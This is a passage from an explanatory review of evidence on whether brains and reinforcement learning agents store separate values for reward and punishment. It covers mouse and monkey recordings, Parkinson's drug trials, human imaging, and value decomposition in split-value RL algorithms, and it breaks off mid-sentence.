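This rule distinguishes an eventful action from an uneventful one. But an action that brings a reward of either 2 or 6 also has a spread of 2, although it never brings a punishment. In this model, the two pathways together store how good an action is on average and how much its results vary. Finding out whether real D1 and D2 neurons store benefits and costs, or a mean and a spread, requires recording from them.

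### Better and worse outcomes in the mouse striatum

Lowet, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning*, tested whether the striatum learns more than the average reward. In distributional reinforcement learning, an agent learns the possible outcomes and how likely each one is. Thirsty mice smelled six odours. Two predicted no water, two predicted 4 microlitres, and two predicted either 2 or 6 microlitres with equal probability. The last two pairs therefore predicted the same mean amount, and the mice licked equally in anticipation of both. Using two odours for each prediction let the researchers separate responses to the odour from responses to what it predicted.

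The team recorded 13,997 neurons in 12 mice with Neuropixels, thin probes that record many neurons at once. Activity patterns were more similar for two odours that predicted the same range of rewards than for one that predicted a fixed reward and one that predicted a variable reward. A program trained to tell one fixed-reward odour from one variable-reward odour could also distinguish the other such pair better than chance. The striatum therefore encoded the spread of rewards as well as their mean.

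The Neuropixels recordings did not distinguish D1 from D2 neurons. To do that, the researchers used a microscope to image calcium, which rises when neurons fire, in mice with one type labelled. They compared the results with a model containing many value predictors, some optimistic and some pessimistic. An optimistic predictor learns more from positive errors than from negative ones, and a pessimistic predictor does the opposite. If a predictor learns from positive errors at rate α+ and from negative errors at rate α−, let τ = α+ / (α+ + α−). For an odour that predicts 2 or 6 microlitres, the predictor settles where the two kinds of error balance:

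τ (6 − V) = (1 − τ)(V − 2), so V = 2 + 4τ

For the variable odour, an optimistic predictor with τ = 0.75 settles at 5 and a pessimistic one with τ = 0.25 settles at 3. Both settle at 4 for the fixed odour and at 0 for the no-water odour. If D1 neurons are optimistic, the difference between their responses to the variable and no-water odours should be larger than the difference between their responses to the fixed and no-water odours. If D2 neurons are pessimistic, it should be smaller. Lowet and colleagues found both patterns. D1 neurons preferentially encoded the upper end of the range of rewards, and D2 neurons the lower end.

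They then used light to excite or silence each type in the two seconds between the odour and the water, and measured licking. The results fitted the usual view that D1 neurons promote behaviour and D2 neurons suppress it. Silencing D2 neurons increased licking, sometimes more for odours that predicted water than for those that did not. The model with optimistic D1 and pessimistic D2 neurons predicted these differences between odours better than most of the alternatives they tested.

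Destroying the dopamine supply on one side of the brain disrupted the coding of spread there but left the coding of the mean intact. The mean may still have been coded because some dopamine neurons survived, because the other side of the brain supplied it, or because the striatum can learn it without dopamine.

This is strong evidence that D1 and D2 neurons are more than mirror images of each other. But the worst outcome in this experiment was getting no water. Since r- was 0 on every trial, a split-value learner would have had Q- = 0 for all six odours. Lowet and colleagues found a division between better and worse outcomes on one scale of reward. The experiment used only water, so it can't show whether that scale continues below zero, with D2 neurons encoding an air puff as an even worse outcome than no water, or whether other cells handle air puffs.

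In other recordings, described in *Differential coding of reward and movement information*, Shin, Kim and Jung (2018) found that activity in D1 neurons tended to rise with the value of a reward, while activity in D2 neurons tended to fall. They suggested that the striatum represents value in the relative activity of the two groups. We would expect this pattern if the two groups together encoded a single value.

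Daw, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning dynamically regulates stimulus discrimination of ventral striatal D1 receptor expressing neurons*, recorded 95 D1 and 115 D2 neurons while 17 mice learned that one odour predicted sweetened milk and another predicted nothing. D1 neurons became better at distinguishing the odours as the mice did, mainly because their response to the unrewarded odour shrank. D2 neurons changed much less, and their changes did not significantly track behaviour. If D2 neurons were the main store of negative value, one might expect them to do more of the learning about the unrewarded odour. But an odour that never brings milk is disappointing only briefly, so the experiment was a weak test of that idea.

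### A learning rule that reinforces mistakes

In the standard account of the two pathways, the striatum selects an action by activating the D1 neurons that promote it and the D2 neurons that suppress the alternatives. The most serious objection to this account is that if these are the neurons active when dopamine changes, the known learning rules make an animal repeat its mistakes, as Lindsey, Markowitz and colleagues (2025) show in *Dynamics of striatal action selection and reinforcement learning*.

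Their model changes an input to a neuron only if the input and the neuron are both active. For an input with activity x to a neuron with activity y, the simplest version of the two rules is:

D1 neuron: change in strength ∝ δ y x

D2 neuron: change in strength ∝ −δ y x

Suppose a mouse can go left or right. It goes right and gets a shock, so dopamine falls and δ is negative. The active D2 neurons are the ones that suppressed going left, and the fall in dopamine strengthens their inputs. The next time the mouse is there, these neurons suppress going left even more, so the mouse is more likely to go right and get another shock. The D1 neurons that promoted going right do lose strength, but often not enough to outweigh the error in the D2 neurons.

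Good outcomes can cause a similar problem. If the mouse goes right and finds food, the rise in dopamine may weaken the D2 neurons that suppressed going left, making that wrong choice more tempting. D1 neurons usually compensate for this. In simulations with two cues and two actions, the model learned when it received rewards for correct choices but failed when it received only punishments for wrong ones. The standard account therefore fails to explain learning from punishment alone, which the indirect pathway is supposed to support.

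OpAL avoids the problem because it updates only the weights of the action the agent chose. A program can do this easily, but a synapse has no direct access to what the animal did. Lindsey and colleagues argue that models of this kind need some mechanism to direct learning to the right neurons. Assuming that D2 neurons learn very slowly would also avoid the problem, but the team rejects this because experiments indicate that the indirect pathway has a significant role in learning.

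Their solution is a second wave of activity. After the animal chooses, another part of the brain sends the striatum a copy of the decision (an efference copy). This signal excites both the D1 neurons that promote the chosen action and the D2 neurons that suppress it. When the mouse goes right and gets a shock, dopamine falls, which strengthens the D2 neurons that suppress going right.

One might expect exciting neurons that suppress an action to interfere with it, but the arithmetic works out. The choice depends on the difference between D1 and D2 activity, and in the simplest version of the model learning depends on their sum:

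change in (D1 − D2) ∝ δ (D1 + D2)

If D1 activity for going right is 3 and D2 activity is 1, the difference is 2 and the sum is 4. An efference copy that adds 5 to each leaves the difference at 2 but raises the sum to 14. The mouse's choice doesn't change, but it learns much more about the action it took.

Lindsey and colleagues checked this against recordings from freely moving mice. D1 and D2 neurons tuned to the same movement were both active while the mouse made it. Just before the movement, D1 activity tended to be above baseline and D2 activity below it, as the model predicts. The same pattern appeared in the four mice in which both types were visible at once. But these mice were not receiving rewards or punishments as part of a task, so the recordings support the proposed pattern of activity more than its role in learning from harm. The model also requires that efference copies reach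 only the right neurons and that the synapses delivering them be exempt from the usual learning rules. Researchers have not conclusively shown either.

Even if the solution is right, it does not mean that the striatum learns separate values for reward and punishment. Lindsey and colleagues assume that dopamine broadcasts one signed prediction error, and in some of their simulations the difference between D1 and D2 activity is Q, the ordinary value of an action.

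### Shared inputs from the cortex

If the pathways stored benefits and drawbacks separately, one might also expect stimulating their inputs to have opposite effects. In *Asymmetric cortical projections to striatal direct and indirect pathways distinctly control actions*, Klug, Yan and colleagues (2025) used a modified rabies virus, which spreads backwards from a neuron to the cells that send it signals. This let them stimulate the cortical neurons that connect to D1 neurons separately from those that connect to D2 neurons.

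Mice learned to act to receive direct stimulation of their D1 neurons, but not their D2 neurons. When the researchers instead stimulated the cortical inputs to these neurons, mice worked for stimulation of either set of inputs. This was true in two areas of the cortex, with five mice in each group.

The wiring may explain this. In slices of brain tissue, stimulating the inputs to D2 neurons also excited about 73% of the nearby D1 neurons tested, while stimulating the inputs to D1 neurons excited only about 40% of nearby D2 neurons. Activating the supposed input to the indirect pathway therefore activates much of the direct pathway too. However, the rabies virus is toxic to cells, and the cortical neurons also connect to other parts of the brain, so the striatum may not account for the whole effect. The results make it unlikely that the cortex sends information about good outcomes to one pathway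 and bad outcomes to the other through fully separate connections.

### Reward and punishment cells in the amygdala

Studies of the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain best known for its role in fear, provide a more direct test because they have often used real punishments. Lee, writing for Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, describes a 2021 study by Xian Zhang, Bo Li and colleagues in which mice learned that some sounds predicted a drink of water and others a puff of air to the whiskers. One type of neuron responded to the reward sound and another to the punishment sound. The two types were mixed together throughout the amygdala.

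Water and air puffs also activated their respective neurons in untrained mice, so at least part of the division seems to be built in. The built-in part is the response to the outcome itself, which corresponds to r+ and r- arriving in separate channels. The mice had to learn what the sounds meant, so the responses to the sounds are better evidence for separate values, and these responses fit a split-value learner well.

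Recordings from monkeys complicate this. *Complexity and Competition in Appetitive and Aversive Neural Circuits* (Barberini, Morrison and colleagues, 2012) reviews the group's own experiments, in which monkeys saw abstract pictures that predicted water or an air puff to the face. The researchers then swapped the pictures' meanings without warning. The monkeys could not avoid the air puff, so the neurons' activity reflected what the monkeys expected more than any plan to escape. Both the amygdala and the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes involved in judging value, contained positive cells, which fired more for pictures that predicted water, and negative cells, which fired more for pictures that predicted an air puff. When the pictures changed meaning, the cells' responses changed to match within a few trials.

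But both reward and punishment affected these cells' responses. A negative cell also responded differently to a picture that predicted a large drink and one that predicted a small drink. A cell that encoded Q- would respond the same way to both pictures, since neither predicts punishment. The graded responses suggest that positive and negative cells both encode the net value of the monkey's situation, with the sign reversed in the negative cells.

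The speed of learning, however, is evidence for separate values. After a swap, positive cells in the orbitofrontal cortex finished changing many trials before positive cells in the amygdala. Among negative cells, those in the amygdala finished first. If the positive and negative cells in each region read out one shared value, they would change together, and the same region would be ahead for both. So at least one region must learn about good and bad outcomes at different rates. Barberini and colleagues suggest that evolution has preserved a system in the amygdala that learns quickly about threats. But the two groups could learn at different speeds and still settle on the same net value.

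The amygdala and orbitofrontal cortex also influence each other. During learning, activity in the amygdala predicted later activity in the orbitofrontal cortex more strongly than the reverse. After learning, the stronger influence ran from the orbitofrontal cortex to the amygdala. Positive and negative cells do not always have opposite effects on behaviour. A picture that predicts water and one that predicts an air puff can both make a monkey more alert and draw its attention. If an agent only subtracted predicted punishment from predicted reward, the result would be zero when the two were equal, and the agent could not use it to increase alertness or attention.

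### Encoding without control in the prefrontal cortex

A brain region can contain neurons that encode threat even if an animal does not need the region to avoid harm. *Medial prefrontal cortex encodes but is not required to generate goal-directed actions* (Sajid, Zhou and Castro-Alamancos, 2026) reports an example from the medial prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain that researchers often associate with decisions. Its activity encoded some features of an avoidance task, but animals could learn to avoid the threat, and carry out the avoidance, without this area. The experiments with light in the striatum are stronger evidence of a role in behavior, because changing the activity of D1 and D2 neurons changed what the animals did. Recordings of positive and negative cells, like those from the monkeys' amygdala and orbitofrontal cortex, alone cannot show that these cells guide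 the choice between approaching a reward and avoiding a punishment.

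## Drug trials, patients and brain imaging in people

Parkinson's disease kills dopamine neurons, and doctors treat it with drugs that replace or imitate dopamine. Researchers can study dopamine's role in human learning by comparing patients on and off these drugs. In the best-known comparison, *By Carrot or by Stick*, Frank, Seeberger and O'Reilly (2004) found that patients off medication learned better from bad outcomes, while patients on medication learned better from good ones.

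In the main task, people saw two Japanese characters on a screen, chose one, and then saw the word "Correct!" or "Incorrect". In one pair, character A was correct on 80% of trials and character B on the other 20%. In two more pairs, the splits were 70% to 30% and 60% to 40%. Someone who picks A over B may have learned that A is good or that B is bad, so the researchers also paired A and B with characters from the other pairs and tested people without feedback. How often people chose A in these new pairs measured learning from good outcomes, and how often they avoided B measured learning from bad ones.

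The prediction came from the two-pathway account of the striatum. Patients off medication have too little dopamine for strong bursts, so they should learn poorly from good outcomes. Medication should correct this, but it also prevents the normal dips in dopamine, which should make it harder to learn from bad outcomes.

The results fitted the prediction, but the groups were small. The researchers excluded people who failed the easiest pair, which left nine patients on medication, nine off it and 11 healthy older adults. Medication significantly changed the balance between choosing A and avoiding B (p = 0.04), but its effect on each measure alone was not significant. In a second task, with 17 patients on medication and eight off, those off medication were significantly better at avoiding bad options, but those on medication were not significantly better at choosing good ones.

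The training trials showed a similar imbalance. When patients off medication switched to the other character in a pair, their last feedback on that pair had been negative 62% of the time, compared with 49% for patients on medication. There was no such difference for positive feedback. The experiment is therefore better evidence that medication weakens learning from bad outcomes than that it strengthens learning from good ones.

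However, the bad outcome was only the word "Incorrect". Frank and colleagues argue that this is not actively unpleasant and is more like a missing reward. On that reading, the participants never received a punishment, and the experiment compared positive and negative errors in predicting reward. Bódi and colleagues used actual losses. *A network model of basal ganglia for understanding the roles of dopamine* describes their task, in which participants won or lost 25 points depending on which button they pressed for each of four images. Patients who had never taken medication were more sensitive to punishment than both recently medicated patients and healthy people.

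### Whether dopamine changes learning or choice

Grogan, Tsivos and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of dopamine on reinforcement learning and consolidation in Parkinson's disease*, tried to reproduce the 2004 result in three experiments with 18 patients each. Medication did not significantly affect choosing A or avoiding B in any of them. One experiment copied the original task exactly, but the patients barely learned it, so their choices could not show which outcomes they had learned from. They chose A 53% of the time on medication and avoided B 51% of the time off it, compared with 78% and 82% for the original patients.

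Another of the three experiments is a better test. It used an easier version of the task with two pairs of characters, and patients reached about 78% accuracy in training whether or not they had taken their medication. They still showed no effect of medication in the test phase that followed.

Grogan and colleagues also list many studies that found at least part of the original pattern, and conclude that the effect may be weak. The task may partly explain the mixed results, because when another group retested people after seven or eight weeks, those who had seemed to learn better from positive feedback often no longer did. A meta-analysis, *Disrupted reward processing in Parkinson's disease and its relationship with dopamine state*, found only four studies that compared reinforcement learning in the same patients on and off medication. Together they showed no significant difference, but four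 studies are too few to rule one out.

In the 2004 experiment, patients were either on or off medication for both training and test, so the drug could have affected learning or the later choices. Grogan and colleagues describe two studies that separated these stages. In one, some patients trained off medication and took it before the test. Medication during the test made patients choose the rewarded characters more often, while medication during training had no effect. In the other, patients chose a symbol and saw one of two shapes. They learned only after training that one shape meant winning money and the other meant losing it, so they received no rewards or punishments during training. Patients on medication during the test were better at choosing the most rewarded symbol and worse at avoiding the most punished one.

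These results fit a drug that changes the mixing weight, as dopamine does in OpAL. A drug that only made choices more consistent would have improved both choosing and avoiding. The opposite effects suggest that the brain keeps some information about good and bad outcomes separate until it makes a choice. But the patients could have remembered how often each symbol led to each shape, rather than learning Q+ and Q-.

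### Drug trials in healthy people

Parkinson's disease affects more than dopamine, so trials in healthy people are a cleaner test of whether drugs can shift reward and punishment separately. Mkrtchian, Qiu and colleagues (2025) combined 107 randomised, placebo-controlled studies of healthy volunteers in *Dopamine and serotonin differentially associated with reward and punishment processes in humans*. The 68 dopamine studies included about 2,300 people on a drug and about as many on placebo, and the 39 serotonin studies included about 1,500 in each group.

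The researchers expressed each effect as the difference between drug and placebo, in standard deviations. An effect of 0.18 means that the average person on the drug scores higher than about 57% of people on placebo. Some drugs lower dopamine or serotonin activity instead of raising it, so the researchers reversed the sign of those drugs' effects. The table shows the effect of raising each chemical, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

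| Measure | Raising dopamine | Raising serotonin |
|---|---|---|
| All reward measures | 0.18 (0.09 to 0.28) | 0.02 (-0.33 to 0.36) |
| All punishment measures | -0.06 (-0.26 to 0.13) | 0.22 (-0.04 to 0.49) |
| Learning from or sensitivity to reward | 0.26 (0.11 to 0.40) | No clear effect |
| Learning from or sensitivity to punishment | No clear effect | 0.32 (0.05 to 0.59) |

The last two rows give some support for dopamine affecting reward more than punishment, but they don't settle whether serotonin affects punishment more than reward. A clear effect on one measure and an unclear effect on another do not show that the two effects differ, so the effects have to be compared directly. If we treat the overall estimates as independent, dopamine's effect on reward exceeds its effect on punishment by 0.24, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.46. Serotonin's effect on punishment exceeds its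 effect on reward by 0.20, but the interval runs from about -0.24 to 0.64, which includes zero.

The dopamine result also depends on how low-dose studies are classified. Dopamine neurons have receptors that limit the neurons' own dopamine release, and a low dose of a drug that imitates dopamine may act mainly on these receptors, lowering dopamine activity instead of raising it. Mkrtchian and colleagues coded low-dose studies on this assumption. When they coded them by the drugs' usual effects instead, the association with reward learning became negligible, although dopamine still made people respond more vigorously for rewards. The overall reward result also showed signs of publication bias, meaning that studies with weak or negative results may have gone unpublished.

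Heterogeneity, the disagreement between studies beyond chance, was low to moderate for dopamine on the main measures and substantial for serotonin in both overall categories. Removing outlying studies raised serotonin's overall effect on punishment to 0.32, with an interval of 0.10 to 0.54. Most of the serotonin studies lowered serotonin by depleting tryptophan, which the body uses to make it, and researchers dispute how strongly this affects the brain. Many studies in the meta-analysis also had a high risk of bias in how they assigned people to groups.

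Six serotonin studies measured Pavlovian responses to punishment in the same people on drug and placebo. Raising serotonin strengthened these responses by 0.36. In these tasks, people tend to hold back when they face a possible loss, even if acting would prevent it. The result fits Boureau and Dayan's point that punishment and inhibition usually go together. It could reflect a separate influence on action without any change in learning.

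Even if dopamine affected only gains and serotonin only losses, that would not prove that people store two values. The two chemicals might only set how strongly gains and losses count when they arrive. A drug that raised the weight on gains by 20% would then turn a gain of 10 into 12 and leave a loss of 10 unchanged, but the brain could still add the two results and learn one value. The drug trials are therefore better evidence about whether the signals are separate than about what the brain stores.

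### Three weeks of escitalopram

Doctors prescribe antidepressants for weeks or months, while many experiments use a single dose. In *Computational modelling and neural correlates of reinforcement learning following three-week escitalopram* (2025), Langley, Murray and colleagues gave 32 healthy volunteers 20 milligrams of escitalopram a day and another 32 a placebo, for an average of 26 days. The volunteers then lay in a brain scanner and chose between two pictures at a time. In some pairs, one picture won money 70% of the time and the other 30%. In others, the pictures lost money at the same rates.

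Escitalopram had no significant effect on accuracy or reaction time. The researchers also fitted a learning model with separate learning rates for reward and punishment. On trials with possible losses, the punishment learning rate was 0.15 lower in the escitalopram group. The 90% interval for this difference, -0.31 to -0.01, only just excluded zero, and the researchers found no difference at the 95% level. They made eight comparisons, covering four quantities on two kinds of trial, so about one false positive would be expected at the 90% level.

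The result is also the opposite of the meta-analysis, which linked more serotonin to more learning from punishment. Earlier trials of similar antidepressants gave conflicting results too. According to Langley and colleagues, seven days of treatment strengthened learning from punishment and weakened learning from reward in one study, while two weeks strengthened both in another. Duration may explain some of this, since a single dose can lower serotonin in some brain regions and longer treatment may change the connections between neurons. The trials have not yet established that raising serotonin consistently strengthens or weakens learning from punishment.

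### A model with two prediction errors

Valence-partitioned reinforcement learning, the split-value learner that avoids the problem of dopamine's low firing rate, makes more specific predictions. Kishida and Sands (2021), in *A Dynamic Affective Core to bind the Contents, Context, and Value*, proposed the model. Sands, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Valence-partitioned learning signals drive choice behavior and phenomenal subjective experience in humans*, tested it on 47 people in a brain scanner. The model calculates two prediction errors after every outcome:

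δ+ = r+ + γ+ max Q+(s′, a′) − Q+(s, a)

δ- = r- + γ- min Q-(s′, a′) − Q-(s, a)

Each error updates its own value at its own learning rate, and choices depend on the sum of Q+ and Q-. Sands and colleagues write punishments as positive amounts and take a maximum for both reward and punishment. If punishments are written as negative numbers, the maximum for punishment becomes a minimum. Their task could not test this worst-case assumption, because people made no further choices between picking a picture and receiving the outcome.

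The task had 150 trials and six pictures. Three pictures brought a gain or nothing, with a 25%, 50% or 75% chance of a gain, and the other three brought a loss or nothing, with the same chances of a loss. Gains and losses were $1 at first. Halfway through, the amounts changed, and people began to face choices between a gain picture and a loss picture.

The split-value model explained the choices better than a single-value model in both groups of participants, one of 20 people and one of 27. The researchers scored each model by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the data, with a correction for flexibility. The split-value model scored 164 units higher, which is decisive by the usual standards. But the advantage for any one choice was small. On a related measure of how well the models predict new data, the single-value model gave an average probability of about 57% to the choice a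 person made and the split-value model about 59%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The estimated learning rate was 0.20 for gains and 0.66 for losses, but the 95% interval for the difference included zero. The two discount factors differed more clearly, at 0.71 for gains and 0.15 for losses. Sands and colleagues interpret this as heavier discounting of future punishments. But every outcome came after the same short delay, so the lower discount factor may instead mean that predicted losses had less influence on the choice.

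The main weakness is that no picture could bring both gains and losses. If all values start at 0, Q- stays at 0 for a picture that brings only gains, and Q+ stays at 0 for one that brings only losses. The model then learns only one number for each picture, so it makes the same choices as a single-value learner with separate learning rates and discount factors for gain and loss pictures. The single-value model in the study used the same learning rate and discount factor for both. Its worse performance shows that people handled gains and losses differently, but not that they stored two values for anything.

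### What people felt and what the scanner recorded

On about a third of trials, people also rated how they felt about the outcome. An unexpected loss lowered the ratings much more than a missing gain of the same size (estimated effects of -1.4 and -0.33). An unexpected gain raised them more than an avoided loss (0.92 and 0.13). A standard single-value learner has the same error for a missing gain and an unexpected loss, so its errors alone cannot explain these ratings. But people saw on the screen whether they had lost a dollar or received nothing, so they could feel worse about losing the dollar even if their brains learned a single value.

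Sands and colleagues found that activity in the ventral striatum followed reward prediction errors, while activity in the dorsal striatum followed punishment prediction errors. The anterior insula and anterior cingulate cortex followed both. They derived all these errors from the split-value model, so the scans show where activity fits that model but don't test whether a single-value model would fit as well. The scans also measured blood oxygen rather than dopamine or serotonin.

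Researchers can measure dopamine directly in people having brain surgery. Sands, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Sub-second fluctuations in extracellular dopamine encode reward and punishment prediction errors*, did so in the striatum while patients played a similar game. Wake Forest University School of Medicine's *Research Shows Human Behavior Guided by Fast Changes in Dopamine Levels* (2023) reports that dopamine release encoded both reward and punishment prediction errors. If so, dopamine alone could help the brain learn two values, so the number of chemicals involved need not match the number of values learned.

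Other measurements in patients suggest that dopamine combines different kinds of information. Kishida and Sands describe a game in which people bet part of their money on a stock market. When people bet nearly everything, dopamine rose after better-than-expected results and fell after worse ones. When they bet less, the response shrank or reversed. If the market rises after a small bet, the player gains money but misses a larger gain, and the dopamine signal seems to have reflected both.

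The imaging evidence for a shared code comes from Lee, Woo and colleagues (2024). In *Brain representations of affective valence and intensity in sustained pleasure and pain*, they scanned 58 people and looked for brain activity that tracked the experience in the same way during pleasure and pain. They could predict how pleasant or unpleasant the experience was and, separately, how intense it was. The two predictions relied on different parts of the same regions, including the prefrontal cortex, the insula and the amygdala. One would expect a single scale from unpleasant to pleasant if the brain combines reward and punishment into one net value.

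A brain with separate systems could produce the same result, though. *An efficiency framework for valence processing systems inspired by soft cross-wiring* describes how the outputs of a positive and a negative system can be recombined. Their difference gives net value, and their sum gives salience, or how much something matters. If an event scores 8 on the positive system and 3 on the negative one, its net value is 5 and its salience is 11, and the original scores can be recovered from those two numbers. Finding net value and intensity in the brain therefore doesn't rule out separate systems. Each point in a brain scan also covers many neurons, so where reward and punishment neurons are mixed together, as in the mouse amygdala, a scan would show one region that responds to both. The study is also about what people felt at the time, and a brain could use one scale for present feelings and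 two for predictions.

### Wins and losses lead to different samples

People in these tasks learn only about the options they choose. Hao and colleagues show that this alone can make a single-value learner seem to learn differently about wins and losses.

In a simple example, a learner starts with every value at 0, always picks the option with the higher value and uses one learning rate. It chooses between a picture that wins money 70% of the time and one that wins 30% of the time. Its first win with either picture raises that picture's value above 0. Later failures shrink the value but never bring it back to 0, so the learner never switches, even if it started with the worse picture. If the pictures lose money at the same rates instead, the first loss pushes the chosen picture's value below 0 and the learner switches. It keeps sampling both pictures until it has a fair idea of which is worse.

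The learner seems persistent about gains and quick to react to losses. It also ends up with an estimate for both loss pictures but only one gain picture. An experimenter might take this as evidence of a separate, faster system for punishment, even though the learner has one value per picture and one learning rule. Real people explore more than this learner, so the effect in experiments should be weaker.

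Sampling could also explain some drug effects. *Dopamine depletion in Parkinson's increases directed but not random exploration* reports that patients on medication earned far more reward in a search task than patients off it. Patients with depleted dopamine did more directed exploration, which means trying options to learn about them. A drug that changes exploration will change what people learn about gains and losses, even if it doesn't change the learning rule.

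This objection applies most directly to simple measures such as accuracy. A model fitted trial by trial, as in the studies by Sands and colleagues and by Langley and colleagues, takes account of the options each person chose, but it can still mislead if it describes exploration wrongly. Experimenters could avoid much of the problem by showing people the outcomes of both options on every trial, so that everyone sees the same evidence whatever they choose.

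### Different learning rates with one stored value

Even if people learn faster from losses than from gains, they may store only one value. A single-value learner can have one learning rate for positive errors and another for negative ones, as each predictor does in Lowet and colleagues' model of the mouse striatum. If outcomes vary, its single value settles above or below the true average.

Experiments can at least distinguish this asymmetry, which depends on whether an outcome is better or worse than expected, from the one in valence-partitioned learning, which depends on whether gains or losses are at stake.

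| Event | Rate that a single-value learner with two rates uses | Rate that a split-value learner uses |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpected gain | Positive-error rate | Reward rate |
| Expected gain does not come | Negative-error rate | Reward rate |
| Unexpected loss | Negative-error rate | Punishment rate |
| Expected loss does not come | Positive-error rate | Punishment rate |

If people learn as quickly from an avoided loss as from a loss, but more slowly from gains and missed gains, their behaviour fits the right-hand column. Sands and colleagues did not compare their model with a single-value learner like the one in the middle column. Even if behaviour clearly fit the right-hand column best, people might still store one value and adjust their learning rate to the situation.

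A stronger test would use options that bring both gains and losses, and would change the importance of losses after learning. Suppose one option brings +1 or -1 with equal probability and another always brings +0.25. A split-value learner with accurate values has (0.5, -0.5) for the first and (0.25, 0) for the second, and prefers the second. If the experimenter then announces that losses no longer count, it can ignore Q- and switch to the first option at once. A single-value learner has no record of how much of its value came from losses, so it has to learn again from experience. People might also pass this test by remembering individual outcomes and working out the answer, as the patients who saw the two shapes may have done. An experiment could rule that out by using more options and outcomes than anyone could remember.

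## When two learned values lead to different choices from one

While gains and losses both count, a learner that stores a separate value for each may make exactly the same choices as one that stores a single value. Whether its choices differ depends on how it updates and combines the two values. Telling people that losses no longer count could reveal whether they store separate values.

### Why splitting alone changes nothing

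Suppose the delivery robot follows a fixed policy and uses the same discount factor for rewards and punishments. The feedback at each step is r+ + r-, so the return is the discounted sum of the rewards plus the discounted sum of the punishments. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the values add up too:

Q(s, a) = Q+(s, a) + Q-(s, a)

*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) proves this for any number of feedback components, each with its own weight.

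The equality also holds while the agent is learning, if it keeps its values in a table and updates both with the same step size and the same next action a′. The two prediction errors are:

δ+ = r+ + γ Q+(s′, a′) − Q+(s, a)

δ- = r- + γ Q-(s′, a′) − Q-(s, a)

The two errors add up to r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a), which is the error of a single-value learner. If Q+ and Q- add up to Q at the start, they still do after every update.

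An algorithm called Sarsa meets this condition, because its updates use the action that the agent actually takes next. In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Russell and Zimdars (2003) built an agent from several sub-agents, each with its own reward, and a central arbitrator that chose the action with the highest total value. The whole agent reached the best overall policy when every sub-agent learned with Sarsa, but not when each used Q-learning for its own reward. In *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) prove that the sub-agents can also reach the best policy if each one updates its value using the action with the highest total value, instead of the action that is best for itself alone.

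Even when splitting a learned value into components doesn't affect behaviour, it can help engineers see what an agent expects. MacGlashan and colleagues measure each component's influence by how much the agent's choice would change without it. A large component can have no influence if it is the same for every action. For example, if every action in a room has a punishment value of -20, a robot has a good reason to stay out, but once it is inside, punishment doesn't affect which action it chooses.

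### Weights, learning rates and discounts

The simplest way to break the equality is to give the two values different weights. If Q- counts twice as much as Q+, the agent acts like a single-value learner whose designer has doubled every punishment, provided both values are accurate for the policy the agent follows. Keeping the values separate lets the designer change the weights later and recalculate the total immediately. But the new total is accurate only for the old policy, so the agent has to update both values if it starts to act differently.

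Some split-value learners combine action probabilities instead of values. Wang and Uchibe (2026), in *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning*, calculate a reward-seeking policy and a pain-avoiding policy, then take their weighted average. If a robot can go left or right, and the first policy goes left 90% of the time and the second only 1%, then with equal weights the robot goes left 45.5% of the time. If it added the values behind these policies and made each action's probability proportional to the exponential of its total, it would go left only about 8% of the time. Averaging policies therefore makes it harder for the pain-avoiding policy to prevent a dangerous action.

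Different learning rates break the equality temporarily. Suppose a visit to a place always brings both +10 and -10, both values start at 0, and the step size is 0.1 for reward and 0.5 for punishment. After one visit, the values are 1 and -5, for a total of -4. After 20 visits, they are about 8.8 and -10, for a total of -1.2, and with more visits the total approaches the correct value of 0. The agent is therefore more cautious while it has little experience, which could make learning safer. But if it stops going there after the first visit, the total stays at -4.

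Different discount factors have a lasting effect. Okada's *Real World Robot Navigation by Two Dimensional Evaluation Reinforcement Learning* uses 0.9 for reward and 0.1 for punishment. Two steps ahead, a reward of 10 is worth 8.1, but a punishment of 10 is worth only -0.1. Okada argues that a robot needs to look far ahead to find its goal but should start avoiding an obstacle only when it is close. If distant obstacles also mattered, the robot would avoid too much of the building. Okada also says the punishment discount factor should be higher in uncertain surroundings, or where a passage ends in something harmful, so the robot keeps farther away. Sands and colleagues' estimates for people show a similar gap, though not necessarily because of delay.

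### When a neural network learns the values

A neural network uses many of the same parameters for different states, and often for both values, so updating one estimate can disturb others, which doesn't happen when each estimate has its own entry in a table. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this with soft actor-critic, a standard deep reinforcement learning method for tasks with continuous actions, such as moving a robot's joints. Across eight simulated tasks, a simple version that split the value into components did significantly worse than the original, even though the components should have added up to the same total.

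They found two causes. Soft actor-critic trains two networks and uses the lower of their predictions, because reinforcement learning tends to overestimate values. The simple version took the lower prediction separately for each component, which made the total too low. Training the components also pushed the shared parameters in conflicting directions. With both problems corrected, the split version slightly outperformed the original overall, though its results varied more.

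A split can also make learning easier. Laroche and colleagues trained a network on 1,000 positions from a small game in which an agent collects five fruits. The network learned better from a simplified value that treats each fruit as if it were the only one than from the theoretically correct value, which is based on the best route to all five. It learned faster still when it predicted each fruit's value separately. A less accurate target can therefore produce better behaviour when training data are limited.

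### Max and min backups

A backup is the update that carries value from the next state back to the current one. Q-learning uses a max backup, which assumes the agent will take the best next action. If a split-value learner uses a max backup separately for Q+ and Q-, its total can be too optimistic.

Suppose a robot can enter a room with two doors. The first door brings a reward of 10 and a punishment of 8, which the designer sends as separate numbers, and the second brings nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, entering the room has a reward value of 0.9 × 10 = 9, based on the first door, and a punishment value of 0, based on the second. The total of 9 is too high because the robot can take only one door. The most it can expect is 0.9 × (10 − 8) = 1.8.

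Laroche and colleagues show that the same error among several rewards can stop an agent from acting at all. Suppose an agent can walk to either of two goals worth 10 each, and reaching one ends the episode. Going to a goal has a total value of 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting has a total value of 0.9 × 10 + 0.9 × 10 = 18, because each part's value is calculated as if the agent will walk to that part's goal next. So the agent waits forever. In a maze game with fruit and ghosts, an agent with this flaw and a discount factor of 0.9 went to the middle and stayed there until a ghost came too close. With a discount factor of 0.4, it played almost perfectly.

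MaxPain, which made early exploration safer in simulations, uses a max backup for reward and a min backup for punishment:

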